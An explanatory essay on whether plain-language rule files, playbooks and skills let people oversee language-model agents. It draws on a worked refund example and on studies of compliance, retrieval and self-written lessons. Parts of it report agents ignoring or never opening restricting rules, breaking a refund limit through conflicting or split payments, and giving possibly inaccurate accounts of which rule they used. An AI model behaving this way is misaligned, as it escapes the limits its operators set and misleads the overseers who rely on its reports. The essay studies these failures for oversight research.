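# Readable strategy libraries for language-model agents: what they let people oversee, and what they guarantee

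## What a strategy library is and what is claimed for it

A strategy library is a stored, editable collection of rules, lessons or procedures, written in ordinary language, that guides an agent. An agent here is a language model that uses tools over many steps, for example to run code, search files, send messages or issue refunds. Each separately stored item is an entry, and an entry that tells the agent what to do is a rule. People write some entries by hand, and agents write others from records of their own earlier runs.

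Interest in such libraries comes largely from the difficulty of overseeing a model through its weights, the billions of numbers that training sets. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, but nobody can read them to find out how it will treat an angry customer. A library is written in plain English, and its advocates hold that people can inspect, audit and correct an agent through it in a way that the weights do not allow.

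### How text steers a model with fixed weights

In most agents of this kind, the model's weights stay fixed after training and only its input, called the context, changes. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (2025) defines context as the set of tokens, or word fragments, that the model receives when it generates output. Adding a sentence to the context shifts the probabilities of everything that comes after it, sometimes hardly at all and sometimes enough that the agent refuses a refund it would otherwise have granted.

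The mechanism fits into a short formula, here slightly simplified from the version that Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, use:

y = π_θ([x; M(x)])

The task is x, M is the whole library, and M(x) is the set of entries the system retrieves for x. The square brackets join the task and entries into a single input, π_θ is the model with weights θ, and y is what the model writes or does. Zhao and colleagues divide M(x) into raw and condensed experience. Raw experience is a stored trajectory, the full record of what the agent saw, wrote and did in one run. Condensed experience is a lesson or rule distilled from trajectories. An entry counts as loaded when its full text is in the model's input during a run.

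An invented example makes the symbols concrete. A retailer runs an agent that answers customers and can issue refunds, and the agent's library holds three rules:

- **R1:** No refund above $200 without a supervisor's approval.
- **R2:** Do not concede a claim merely because the customer is upset.
- **R3:** Customers who mention a chargeback usually have a valid claim, so refund at once.

A chargeback is the reversal of a card payment by the customer's bank. The retailer's staff wrote R1 and R2, and R3 is a lesson the agent drew from earlier conversations. Suppose a customer writes that her $340 coat arrived torn and that she is about to call her bank. Her message is x. If the system loads all three rules, they are M(x). The agent's reply, together with any refund it issues, is y.

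On this account, the library is one of several inputs. The agent also receives the customer's words, the order record, its tools' output and usually a system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. Any of these can conflict with a rule. The model's weights, θ, determine how the rules apply in practice. They determine how much difference "merely" makes in R2, whether a threat to call the bank counts as mentioning a chargeback, and whether R1 or R3 prevails for a $340 coat. Nobody can read θ the way they can read R1. If the retailer moves the same three rules to another model, y may change even though the library has not.

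The text in a library can still greatly improve an agent's performance. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents ACE, a method in which models build a library from experience. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated everyday applications such as email, an agent using DeepSeek-V3.1 averaged 42.4% without a library and 59.4% with one that ACE had built from training tasks. The model's weights were the same in both cases.

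Some agents change both θ and M. In *Cogito, Ergo Ludo*, Wang, Wu and Xu (2025) built an agent that learns small puzzle games and, between games, writes itself a rulebook and a strategic playbook. They contrast this readable strategy with the kind that conventional training stores in a network's weights, but they also train the model's weights on the outcomes of its games. Their agent reached a 54% success rate at Minesweeper, against 26% for an untrained baseline that had the true rules from the start. The written rules clearly mattered, since a version of the agent without them barely improved. But someone who reads the playbook still cannot tell how much of the agent's skill comes from the text and how much from the new weights.

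### Playbooks, rule files and skills

ACE produces a learned playbook of short bullets. Each bullet has an identifier, counters for how often it proved helpful or harmful, and content such as a strategy, a concept from the field or a common mistake. Models write and revise the bullets after each run. R3 is the kind of bullet the playbook would contain.

Rule files are mostly written by people. AGENTS.md is a plain text file at the top level of a software project that gives any coding agent working on the project information such as build commands and coding conventions. Griffiths (2026), in *Measuring AGENTS.md*, traces it to OpenAI's coding agent Codex and reports that other vendors adopted it without any mandate. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, uses a similar file called CLAUDE.md. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* recommends using the file for facts and "always do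 X" rules that should apply in every session, and keeping it under 200 lines. Claude Code also writes its own notes based on users' corrections and preferences, in plain text that users can edit or delete.

Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026) describes a skill as a folder containing a SKILL.md file, which teaches the agent a particular task or domain, and any scripts or reference material the task needs. CLAUDE.md loads at the start of a session, whereas a skill loads only when the user invokes it or the model judges it relevant. Selecting which skills to load is part of what the library does, and the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) accordingly defines a skill library as a store together with a policy for retrieving from it.

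Li (2026), in *Dynamic Agent Skills*, surveyed 124 papers and found "skill" used for six structurally different things, including code functions, written lessons, SKILL.md packages and adapters, which are small sets of additional weights. Li's comparison gives the advocates some support, since people can read written lessons and SKILL.md packages, edit them without retraining and move them between models, but can do none of this with an adapter. It also shows a weakness in written lessons, for which Li records only "indirect" means of verification, whereas a code function can be tested automatically before it enters the library. Li counts an artefact as inspectable if it is "auditable in textual form", a criterion that covers the text but not what the agent does with it.

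These formats are now in wide use. On 22 October 2026 Anthropic handed the skill standard to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body under the Linux Foundation that Anthropic co-founded with Block and OpenAI. Jones's *Agent Skills*, the foundation's announcement, reports over 1 million published skills, nearly 280 million installations and more than 70 agent platforms that support the format. An earlier count from the same registry, in Vercel's *skills night 69000 ways agents are getting smarter*, was about 69,000 skills and two million installations. CDO Magazine reported that more than 60,000 open-source projects and tools had adopted AGENTS.md after its release in August 2025.

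An installation shows only that somebody put a skill where an agent could find it, not that an agent ever loaded the skill or behaved differently as a result. Griffiths similarly says of the AGENTS.md figures that "adoption isn't evidence", because a format can spread through convenience alone.

### The claim about oversight

ACE's developers told VentureBeat in written comments that their method is "far more transparent" because "a compliance officer can literally read what the AI learned". In their paper, they describe contexts as "interpretable and explainable" for users and developers. Developers who make such statements are promising that people can inspect, audit and refine what guides the agent.

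Inspection means reading the library to learn what guidance the agent has. The claim for inspection is most ambitious when designers try to move the judgement itself from the model into the text. *SHARP* (2026) describes a trading agent whose language model only translates news and other unstructured text into a fixed set of conditions. A written rubric contains the financial judgement and is revised in response to market results. If the model and the rubric do divide the work this way, reading the rubric shows much more of what drives a trade than reading R2 shows of what drives a refund, because R2 leaves nearly all the judgement to the model.

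Auditing means tracing an entry back to its origin and an action back to the entry that led to it. Vendors have done much to support the first kind of tracing. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* advertises a log of every change, which shows developers which agent and session a memory came from, and a way to restore earlier versions. *SkillWiki* (2026) adds a browsable graph of each skill's sources, dependencies and past versions, and calls the result "auditable, traceable, and reversible". It gives users' decisions precedence over automated ones, but in its default mode agents can propose, review and release changes with no person involved.

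Such records would show the retailer which conversations produced R3, but not whether R3 was the reason for yesterday's refund. ACE's counters come closer to showing that, but they rely on the model to mark which bullets it found useful or misleading as it works. This is self-reported attribution, the agent's own statement of which rule it applied, and its value as evidence depends on whether such statements are true.

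Proponents also claim that people can correct an agent's behavior by editing the text. ACE's developers told VentureBeat that lawyers, analysts and doctors, not just AI engineers, could shape what a system knows by editing its playbook, and that a company could delete an outdated or legally sensitive item without retraining anything. Jones also welcomes this shift in influence, which lets the person who understands the work explain directly how to do it. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), another survey, draws a general design lesson from SHARP, whose rubric can be "audited, diffed, and rolled back" (a diff lists the lines that changed between two versions). The evidence is weaker than these claims suggest. Zhang and colleagues list deletion on demand, which they call selective unlearning, among "promising directions for future work", and their benchmark results concern task performance.

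Some builders of these systems are more guarded. *LACUNA* (2026), which proposes skills written as typed program functions, grants that a text skill carries domain knowledge well but calls it "unenforceable", since nothing stops the model from skipping a step. Anthropic similarly tells Claude Code users that the agent treats CLAUDE.md as "context, not enforced configuration", with no guarantee of strict compliance. It advises users who need to block an action whatever the model decides to write a hook, a small program that runs at a fixed point in the agent's work. A hook used this way is an enforced check, meaning a program outside the model that blocks or flags an action that breaks a rule. For R1, the check might be a payment tool that rejects any refund above $200 without an approval code.

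### Four properties under one word

When people call a library interpretable, they may have any of four properties in mind, and each calls for a different kind of evidence.

| Property | Question | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | Can a person understand the entry? | Readers' accounts of what it means |
| Faithful | Does the content of the entry cause the behaviour? | A perturbation test: the same tasks with the entry intact, removed, corrupted or replaced |
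| Complied with | In what share of cases does behaviour match the rule, whatever the cause? | A count of matches and breaches |
| Predictive | Can someone who has read the library say in advance what the agent will do? | Readers' forecasts, set against what happens |

The three promises depend on these properties to different degrees. Inspection in the narrow sense needs only readable text. An auditor who wants to know why the agent refunded the coat needs faithfulness, and so does an editor, because deleting an entry that had no effect won't change the agent's behavior. A compliance officer who has to sign off on the agent needs to understand R1, but also to know how often the agent follows it and what the agent will do in cases R1 doesn't cover.

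A text can be readable without influencing the model. In a trivial case, Claude Code strips certain comments out of CLAUDE.md before the model receives the file, so maintainers can leave one another notes that normally never reach the model. Text that does reach the model can also have little or no effect. When Zhao and colleagues replaced distilled lessons with strings of meaningless symbols, performance often hardly changed. Adapters, by contrast, alter behaviour but contain no readable text.

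Compliance does not require faithfulness. Suppose that for a month no customer asks the refund agent for more than $200. The agent then complies fully with R1, and would have done so even if someone had deleted R1 on the first day. The same is true, though harder to see, when a model would have followed the rule anyway. Zhao and colleagues observed that on knowledge-heavy questions agents often succeed using what they absorbed in training, with little need for the experience in their library. A manager who reads the rule and sees the agent act in line with it has not yet learned anything about what the rule contributes. The manager's forecasts of the agent's behavior may still be correct, but for a reason unrelated to the rule's text.

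Faithfulness also does not guarantee compliance. Suppose that without R2 the agent gives in to 40 of every 100 upset customers with weak claims, and that with R2 it gives in to 15. The rule changes the agent's behaviour, but the agent still breaks it in 15 of every 100 such cases. A supervisor who knows from experience that the agent tends to give in to upset customers could even use that knowledge, together with the library, to predict many of the breaches.

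Rules can also work as written and still surprise the reader. *PolicyBank* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) studies agents under organisational policies. It starts from the observation that written policies always contain ambiguities and gaps, so an agent that follows one to the letter can end up "compliant but wrong". On test cases built around deliberate gaps, existing memory methods, which treat the policy text as beyond question, had almost no success. The refund agent, for example, could send the coat's owner two refunds of $170 without a supervisor's approval, because neither payment is above $200.

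Conflict between entries has a similar effect. R1 applies because the coat costs more than $200, and R3 applies because its owner has mentioned her bank. Anthropic warns that when two rules conflict, Claude may pick one arbitrarily. Both entries might pass a perturbation test on simpler cases, where each changes what the agent does when the other is absent. A reader who knows all three rules would still have to guess whether the agent will pay the $340 or call a supervisor.

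## How entries are written from experience, and what can go wrong

The agent, not the retailer's staff, wrote R3, drawing on its conversations with customers. Whether R3 belongs in the library depends on how the agent derived it from those conversations and on whether it is true.

### One pass through ACE

ACE divides the work of building a playbook among a generator, a reflector and a curator. Zhang and colleagues used the same model, DeepSeek-V3.1, in all three roles, so that no gain could come from a stronger model coaching a weaker one. One pass goes as follows:

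1. The generator attempts a task with the current playbook in its context. It leaves a trajectory and marks the bullets that helped or misled it.
2. The reflector reads the trajectory together with any feedback, such as a program's error message or the correct answer, and draws lessons from it. It may refine them over up to five rounds.
3. The curator condenses the lessons into a few candidate bullets.
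4. An ordinary program, with no language model in it, merges the candidates into the playbook. It appends new bullets under new identifiers, updates the helpful and harmful counts of existing ones, and removes near-duplicates.

ACE repeats this for every training task and can go through the whole set five times. The refund agent might have reached R3 the same way. A customer mentions a chargeback, the agent pays, and the customer thanks it. The reflector links the mention to the good outcome, and the curator writes the rule.

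The feedback in the second step is the loop's only evidence of whether an attempt succeeded. On AppWorld, where the agent can see its code run or fail, ACE did almost as well without the correct answers (57.2%) as with them (59.4%). FiNER, a benchmark in which models label figures in financial filings, provides no such feedback. An agent that updated its playbook as it worked through FiNER scored 76.7% when it received the correct answer after each attempt. Without the answers it scored 67.3%, which is worse than the 70.7% it scored with no playbook. Refunds look more like FiNER, since a customer who receives $340 will usually be pleased whether or not the coat was torn.

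### Why ACE adds bullets instead of rewriting the text

Dynamic Cheatsheet, an earlier method, has a model rewrite the entire library after each task. When Zhang and colleagues ran it on AppWorld, the library had grown to 18,282 tokens by step 60, and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model cut the library to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent reached with no library. Zhang and colleagues call this context collapse. A model that has to restate a long text tends to shorten it, and the library loses whatever the model leaves out.

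ACE avoids this because its curator writes only the new bullets and a program merges them. The collapse is a single case, but a broader comparison also favors incremental updates. On AppWorld's normal test tasks, the agent averaged 53.3% without ACE, 56.9% with a version of ACE that lacked incremental updates, and 70.3% with the full method. Incremental updating therefore accounts for roughly four fifths of the gain. It also helps a human reviewer, who can read the day's additions without checking whether R1 still has its old wording. The drawback is that the library tends to grow.

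Careful merging preserves false bullets as well as true ones. Zhang and colleagues instructed the reflector to produce harmful lessons at regular intervals while ACE learned FiNER. With one harmful reflection in every five steps, accuracy was still 76.1%, against 78.3% with none. Accuracy fell below the score without a playbook, to 66.7%, only when every reflection was harmful. They present this as robustness, which is right for accuracy. But it also means that a library can improve an agent's results while containing bad advice, so someone reading the playbook cannot take a good benchmark score as evidence that any particular bullet is correct.

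Some bad entries, unlike R3, are easy to spot because they contain a detail that clearly doesn't belong in a general rule. One AppWorld prompt in the same paper's appendix includes a general strategy for splitting bills among roommates, with an instruction to label payment requests "I paid for cable bill." That label presumably came from one training task.

### Lessons drawn from bad luck

An agent can make a good decision, get a bad result by chance, and then write a lesson advising against that decision. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, measured how often such a lesson changes what the agent does next.

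The experiment used 256 invented tasks, such as exporting sales records, each with two interchangeable tools. In a log of at least 180 past runs per tool, one tool succeeded 80–93% of the time and the other 50–70%. The experimenter scripted a previous run in which an agent picked one of the tools and either succeeded or hit a temporary error. A model wrote a lesson from that run, using the instructions of ReasoningBank, a published method for storing agents' lessons. A fresh session of the same model then received the full log, the result of the previous run and one stored item, and named the tool it would call first next time. Nakayashiki publicly posted the design and analysis code before running the study on 11 models, which gave 90,084 valid answers.

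When the previous run had used the better tool, the models chose the worse one next at these rates:

| Stored item | Previous run succeeded | Previous run failed by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Lesson written from that run | 0.1% | 11.6% |
| Irrelevant fact | 0.1% | 0.4% |

Learning of a failure might make a model less likely to choose a tool even without a lesson, so the analysis subtracts that effect: (11.6 − 0.1) − (0.4 − 0.1) = 11.2 percentage points. The lesson added no evidence, since the model could already see the log, which still supported choosing the better tool.

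Some of the 11.2 points may reflect reasonable choices rather than errors. The effect was 4.2 points in the half of the tasks where the log stated that failures were independent one-off events, and 18.1 points in the other half, where a model could reasonably have taken a recent failure as a sign that the tool had broken. The 11.2 points are also an average across models that differed widely. With the lesson from the failed run, Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39.1% of the time, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did.

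The lessons often look sensible. Qwen 3.8 Max wrote that after a backup tool fails, the agent should immediately try the other one in the same run. This is decent advice about recovery, and a reviewer might well approve it, but in the next session the agent applied it to the first choice of a new run. Grok 4.7 concluded from a single failure that "historical success rate is a weak tie-break, not a health check". After the same kind of failure, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote that one failure was "expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)" and advised keeping the tool. All three lessons are fluent and confident, so a reader without the log would have trouble telling which to trust.

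A reviewer who tested the agents only with planted bad instructions could also miss the problem. Kimi K3 never followed an entry that was just an instruction to use the worse tool, but it chose that tool 12.5% of the time when it read a lesson it had written itself after a chance failure.

Good luck did much less damage. After the worse tool had succeeded by chance, models chose it again in 0.4% of cases with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant fact. Nakayashiki suggests, but did not test, that ReasoningBank's instructions may explain the difference. After a failure, the model is instructed to work out why the run failed, which presupposes that something was wrong with it. Two changes to the instructions reduced the harm. Adding three sentences that instructed the model to judge the decision by what was known beforehand lowered the rate from 11.6% to 7.5%. Using a single instruction for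 both successes and failures, with the option of saying that nothing needed to change, lowered it to 3.1%. Neither change reliably helped Mistral Large 4, and the study did not test whether they also stop agents from learning when a tool really has broken.

The refund agent is in a harder position than these models, because it has no log of past claims to set against R3.

### Lessons about the wrong task

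Luck can mislead even an agent that remembers its run correctly. *Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) studied agents whose written memories get the task wrong. The agents used Reflexion, in which a model writes a reflection after each failed attempt and reads it before the next. The study used existing logs of GPT-3.5 Turbo attempting 134 household tasks, up to 15 times each, in a text-based simulation called ALFWorld.

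Fifty of the tasks needed at least one reflection. In 16 of those, at least half of the reflections after the first were near-copies of earlier ones, and none of the 121 reflections on these 16 tasks named the task's object. One task was to put a cool mug in a coffee machine. All 14 reflections on it were about a tomato and a microwave, although the agent received the correct task description at the start of every attempt. Dixit and colleagues call this memory confabulation. Their test is crude, because a sound reflection about where to search would also fail if it didn't name the object, but the reflections about the tomato are almost certainly a real case.

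A rerun of the 16 tasks, with the memory wiped before each attempt, tested whether the false memories did any harm. The agent solved two tasks on the first attempt that had taken it seven and eight attempts with its reflections. The evidence of harm rests on these two tasks, because the results for the other 14 are hard to interpret. The agent failed each of those ten times in a row without memory, and the paper lists most of them as solved within ten attempts in the original runs but also reports that none were.

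Their remedy is to have a program diagnose the failure instead of the model. The program searches the trajectory for actions for which the simulator returned "Nothing happens" and for actions that the agent kept repeating, and inserts them into the reflection prompt. The share of reflections that named the right object rose from zero to 86%, though the new prompt also restates the task, which probably explains part of the rise. The agent solved three of the 16 tasks, one more than with no memory.

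GPT-3.5 Turbo is a very old model, and mistakes this bad may now be rare. GPT-4o mini, also long superseded, named the right object in every reflection without the remedy. The lessons from luck are a more current worry, because models released in 2026 wrote and followed them.

### An agent that withdrew its own entries

Agents can also find and correct their own false entries, at least where they keep getting clear results. *ALPHALAB* (Hogan, Chen et al., 2026) describes a system from Morgan Stanley that runs research experiments without human help. A model acting as Strategist proposes experiments, other instances of the model carry them out, and the Strategist records the findings in a playbook that all later calls receive.

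In one campaign, Claude Opus 4.6 had 20 minutes to train the best small language model it could. Its early playbook entries recommended deep, 20-layer networks. When these did badly in experiments 15 to 20, the Strategist wrote that 14 or more layers were "too deep for 20-minute budget". In a second campaign, on forecasting road traffic, the Strategist first favoured various corrections to the finished forecasts, then dropped the idea after 14 failed attempts. In both cases it kept testing what it had recommended, and every test returned a score on the same scale.

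The same traffic playbook shows how an entry can prevent such tests. After about ten experiments, a type of model called TFT had an error of roughly 0.0226, against 0.0227 for the runner-up. The Strategist recorded TFT as "the clear winner", although a gap of 0.0001 was far too small to justify the word "clear". It then spent almost all its remaining experiments on TFT and never tried the type that GPT-5.2 found best in its own campaign. TFT did end up slightly ahead of GPT-5.2's choice, with an error of 0.0214 against 0.0220, so focusing on it may have been a good decision.

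Chance could also explain the playbook's apparent benefit. Hogan and colleagues report that the language-model campaign scored 2.5% worse without a playbook (0.994 against 0.970, where lower is better). But when they ran the full system five times from identical inputs, the scores ranged from 0.964 to 1.020 and averaged 0.994, the same as the single run without a playbook.

### Rules that cover only part of what the agent learned

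A lesson can be true and still leave out most of what makes an agent succeed, as Srivastava, Colas and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Policy Learning with a Language Bottleneck*. In their method, an agent collects experience, and a language model compares the agent's best and worst episodes and writes a rule that separates them. The agent then learns a new policy, or way of choosing actions, with the rule as a guide, and the cycle repeats.

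For agents that learn by trial and error, the rule enters the training through one extra term. When the agent updates its estimates, it assumes that its next action will be

a′ = argmax_a [Q(s′, a) + λ log π_L(a | s′)]

Here s′ is the next state, such as a position in a maze, and Q(s′, a) is the agent's current estimate of the reward that action a will bring there. The term π_L(a | s′) is the probability that a language model assigns to action a after reading rule L, and λ sets how much the rule counts. If the rule is to go right on every blue cell, the second term strongly favours going right on those cells. On any other cell it adds the same amount to every action, so the choice depends only on Q. After training, the agent takes the action with the highest Q in each state. A person who has read the rule knows something about how the agent acts on blue cells, but nothing about how it acts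 in the rest of the maze.

Srivastava and colleagues say that the method works even when a rule is "insufficient to completely describe the target policy". They compare this to driving, where a person can put the meaning of a road sign into words but not their own reflexes. The rules are still useful as advice. Agents learned more slowly when the researchers deliberately generated rules from mislabelled episodes, and the genuine rules improved people's own performance in three studies with human participants.

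### Four cases or four hundred

According to R3, customers who mention a chargeback usually have a valid claim. Suppose only half of them actually do. The chance that four in a row have valid claims is then (1/2)⁴, or 1 in 16. But an agent that searches its conversations for lessons can consider many patterns, such as customers who mention a lawyer, write in capitals or attach a photograph. If it considers 50 such patterns, with four cases of each and even odds in every case, an average of about three will have perfect records by luck alone, and the agent could turn each into a confident rule.

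Suppose instead that the agent had seen 400 customers mention a chargeback, and 380 of them had valid claims. If such claims were valid only half the time, chance could not plausibly produce that result. But the agent would still write the same sentence, because "usually" describes both 4 out of 4 and 380 out of 400.

Simple success rates make matters worse, since they put the four cases (100%) ahead of the four hundred (95%). Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Memory as Belief*, object to scores of this kind because they treat one success in one attempt like 97 in 100. They represent the value of a memory as a Beta distribution, which describes how plausible each possible success rate is. If every rate is equally plausible at the start, s successes and f failures give Beta(1 + s, 1 + f), with a mean of (s + 1)/(s + f + 2). For R3 the results are:

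- **4 of 4:** a mean of 5/6, or 83%, with a 95% chance that the true rate is above 55%.
- **380 of 400:** a mean of 381/402, or 95%, with a 95% chance that the true rate is above about 93%.

The larger sample now comes out ahead, as it should, but the calculation doesn't account for the 49 other patterns the agent may have considered. In Xu and colleagues' system, a small trained model predicts the two parameters from the task and the memory, so a person can't check them just by counting cases.

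What would tell the two versions of R3 apart is a provenance record, an account of the evidence behind the entry. For the retailer it might look like this:

| Field | R3 from four cases | R3 from four hundred |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in which a customer mentioned a chargeback | 4 | 400 |
| Valid claims among them | 4 | 380 |
| Basis for calling a claim valid | The customer thanked the agent | Staff inspected the returned goods |
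| Valid claims among other customers | Unknown | 1,400 of 2,000 |
| Patterns the agent considered | 50 | 1 |

The fourth row matters because R3 treats the chargeback as informative. If 95% of all customers had valid claims, the agent would learn nothing from a customer mentioning a chargeback. Vendors already offer change logs that could identify the session in which an agent wrote R3, but knowing the session alone doesn't fill in any of these rows.

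The record also needs dates, to separate the evidence for R3 from its later use. Once R3 is in the library, the agent refunds these customers immediately and stops checking their claims. Suppose it wrote the rule after four conversations and then applied it in 396 more, all of which ended with a grateful customer. ACE's helpful count could reach 396 even though nobody had established that any of those claims was valid.

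## Which entries reach the model

The retailer's staff read the whole library, M, but the model receives only M(x), the entries the system picks for the task. A rule can therefore be true, clear and approved by the staff but have no influence on the case of the $340 coat, because it wasn't picked. M(x) is nearly the same as M for a short rule file such as CLAUDE.md, but it can be much smaller for skills and large playbooks.

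### Five levels from library to outcome

Shuyang Zhang (2026), in *What Does a Skill Actually Do?*, reviews how researchers evaluate tools and skills, and separates five levels at which they take measurements. Suppose the retailer has stored each of its three rules as a skill. The coat might then pass through the levels like this:

| Level | Question | The $340 coat |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Which entries can the agent see or call? | The system prompt lists the names and descriptions of R1, R2 and R3 |
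| Retrieval | Which entries does a search rank highest? | R3 comes first, R2 second |
| Activation | Which entries does the agent load? | It opens R3 only |
| Use | Does the agent follow what it loaded? | It decides to refund at once |
| Outcome | Did the task succeed, and at what cost and risk? | It pays $340 without approval |

Someone reading the library sees three rules of equal standing, but only one of them had reached the model when it paid. Small losses at each level also add up. If an entry must pass the first three levels and passes each one 90% of the time, its text reaches the model in 0.9³, or 73%, of runs.

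The order can vary, as Zhang points out. Some systems list every skill and let the model choose, while others search first and show only a shortlist. In a multi-step run, the sequence can repeat at every step, so the agent might open R1 after it has sent the money.

Retrieval usually works by resemblance. Song, Pu and Zhao (2026), in *SkillOps*, a system for maintaining skill libraries, score each skill s against a task τ like this:

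r(s, τ) = λ r_BM25(s, τ) + (1 − λ) r_sem(s, τ)

BM25 is a standard search score that rises with the number of words two texts share and gives rare words more weight. The second score compares the texts' meanings, and λ sets the balance between the two scores. SkillOps keeps a skill if it scores above a threshold and its preconditions hold.

Both halves of the formula favour entries that resemble the task. The customer's message mentions her bank, which is close in meaning to R3's "chargeback", but it doesn't mention supervisors or approval. R3 could easily outrank R1, the rule that should have stopped the payment. Rules about tone or formatting can rank even lower, because they apply to every task without resembling any particular one.

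### What a listing does by itself

A skill can affect a run even if the agent never opens it, because its name and description are in the system prompt and shift the model's output as any other text would. Zhang cites work by Tank and Nama for this effect and draws it as a separate path from exposure to outcome that skips the levels in between.

Suppose R3's description reads "Refund at once when a customer mentions a chargeback". The agent doesn't need to open the file, because the description already contains the advice. A record of opened files would then omit R3, and the auditor might wrongly conclude that it played no part. An editor could make a similar mistake by adding exceptions only to the body of R3.

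Zhang adds that a longer input can change an agent's behaviour even when the system has selected the right entry. Each skill added to the list could therefore affect unrelated tasks.

### How often agents open the files they have

In *OpenSkillEval*, Ying, Ai and colleagues (2026) tested popular community skills on tasks that involved making slide decks, websites, posters, charts and reports. They installed a relevant skill in the folder where each agent looks for skills, gave the agent a task without mentioning the skill, and sampled 100 runs per agent. On average, agents opened the SKILL.md file in about 48% of runs. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the strongest models in the test, opened it in only about 20%.

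When the instructions told the agent to use the skill, the average rose to 94%, and agents opened the file after 3.3 steps instead of 4.4. Even then, Claude Opus 4.6 opened it in fewer than half of the chart and report tasks, compared with more than 95% of the slide tasks.

Ying and colleagues also looked at what agents did after opening a skill. A judging agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 broke each skill's workflow into steps and marked each step as followed, skipped or contradicted in the trajectory. Agents skipped some steps and sometimes contradicted the procedure, including in runs where the user had told them to use the skill. These judgements deserve some caution because the paper's human checks cover the scores for finished work, not the marking of steps.

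Leaving a skill unopened may be sensible. On charts and reports, the tasks where Claude Opus 4.6 most often did not open the skill, skills improved the average score by less than 0.04 on a five-point scale. On slides, where it nearly always opened the skill, all six skills improved the visual design. Ying and colleagues suggest that the model opens a skill when it predicts that the skill will help.

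Opening only the entries that look useful works much better for templates than for restrictions. A slide template helps the agent finish its task, but R1 gets in the way of a quick refund, so an agent trying to satisfy the customer has little reason to open it.

Rules for contributors to open-source software are restrictions of this kind, and agents rarely look for them. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) collected 455 rules on AI-generated contributions from 102 communities, which keep them in contributor guides, templates, AGENTS.md or separate policy files. When four frontier models worked on tasks under such rules, they opened the relevant policy file on their own in 3.5% of runs, excluding AGENTS.md, which loads automatically.

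Compliance was low and uneven, but it improved sharply when agents received a general reminder, the exact wording of the rule or one round of feedback. They then disclosed their use of AI in 77–97% of cases and met the verification rules in 90–100%. Much of the original failure therefore came from agents that could follow the rules but had not looked for them.

However, getting a rule into the input doesn't always have such a large effect. In *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026), coding agents either had to find a project's policies themselves or received them all in a single skill-style file. Agents opened the single file in 91.6% of runs, which brought 99.6% of its content into their input, but compliance remained low. They often left out the disclosure of AI use even when the rule was in their input. The reminders may have worked better because they were short and arrived on their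 own, while the file held every policy.

The access rates in these studies run from 3.5% to 94%. Much of the spread seems to depend on whether anything in the agent's input pointed to the file. A retailer therefore has to measure how often its agent opens R1 in its own system, and can't assume the rate will be about half, as it was in the OpenSkillEval test.

### Choosing from a larger library

Yubo Li's survey of skill libraries reports a recurring finding that retrieval from a flat, ungrouped list can get worse as the list grows. Xiaoxiao Li measured this effect directly in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026), writing 200 artificial skills in eight areas, such as mathematics, coding and translation, and tasks that each called for one of them. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini received a task and a list of skills with one-line descriptions, and had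 to name the right skill.

Both models chose correctly more than 90% of the time with up to 20 skills. Accuracy fell steadily beyond 30 skills and was about 20% at 200. Li describes the pattern with this formula:

accuracy ≈ α / (1 + (|S|/κ)^γ) − ε · I(S)

Here |S| is the number of skills, α is the accuracy with a small library, and γ controls how steeply accuracy falls. The last term subtracts a penalty for similarity, where I(S) measures how much the skills resemble one another and ε measures how sensitive the model is to that resemblance. Without this term, κ is the library size at which accuracy has halved. Li's fitted κ was about 92 skills for GPT-4o mini and 84 for GPT-4o, so the stronger model's accuracy did not hold up to a larger library size. Li calls the drop a phase transition, but the fitted curve falls smoothly and has no sharp limit below which a library is safe.

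A second experiment tested the effect of similarity separately from library size. When 20 skills were all clearly different, both models chose correctly every time. Li then kept the total at 20 but used ten pairs of skills with similar descriptions, such as one that adds numbers and one that averages them. Accuracy fell by 18–30%. With two similar alternatives to each skill, it fell by 17–63%, depending on the model and the number of skills. A model can therefore choose the wrong skill even from a library short enough for a person to read in a few minutes.

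When Li put the skills' full instructions in the list, their length made no clear difference to accuracy. The accuracy curves for instructions of about 30, 100 and 300 tokens per skill largely overlapped.

GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini are old models, and current ones probably cope with longer lists. But many systems use a separate search program to choose entries, and such programs have the same difficulty with larger libraries. In *SkillZip*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested SkillDAG, an existing method that retrieves whole skills using a graph of how they relate. They kept the test queries fixed and enlarged the library from 200 to 100,000 skills. The share of queries for which SkillDAG ranked the right skill first fell from 72.1% to 41.8%, and the share for which it chose a similar but wrong skill rose from 8.5% to 48.2%.

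Few companies have 100,000 skills of their own, but an agent that searches a public registry may face more than that. A reviewer can also easily miss that an agent chose a similar but wrong skill. For example, a skill for refunding damaged furniture looks plausible in the record of a dispute about a coat, even if its spending limit differs from that of the correct skill.

### What poor selection costs

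In *EconSkills* (Quan and Liu, 2026), choosing the wrong skill could leave the agent worse off than having no skill. GPT-5 wrote 50 skills for finding economic figures on official websites, each based on one task that an agent had already solved. An agent running on GPT-5 mini then attempted 360 tasks on the live websites. The library contained a skill from the same family of tasks for 150 of them, but not for the other 210.

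| Skills in the agent's input | Matching skill exists (150 tasks) | No matching skill (210 tasks) | All 360 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0% | 16.7% | 28.1% |
| Five retrieved | 48.0% | 14.3% | 28.3% |
| Five random | 41.3% | 12.4% | 24.4% |
| One, marked as optional | 46.0% | 11.4% | 25.8% |
| All fifty | 18.0% | 6.7% | 11.4% |

The agent attempted each task once per condition, so most of the small differences could be chance. Overall, the results with no skills and with five retrieved skills differ by one task. The collapse with all fifty skills is far too large to be chance, though Quan and Liu did not establish whether it came from input length, conflicting instructions or the difficulty of judging which skill applied.

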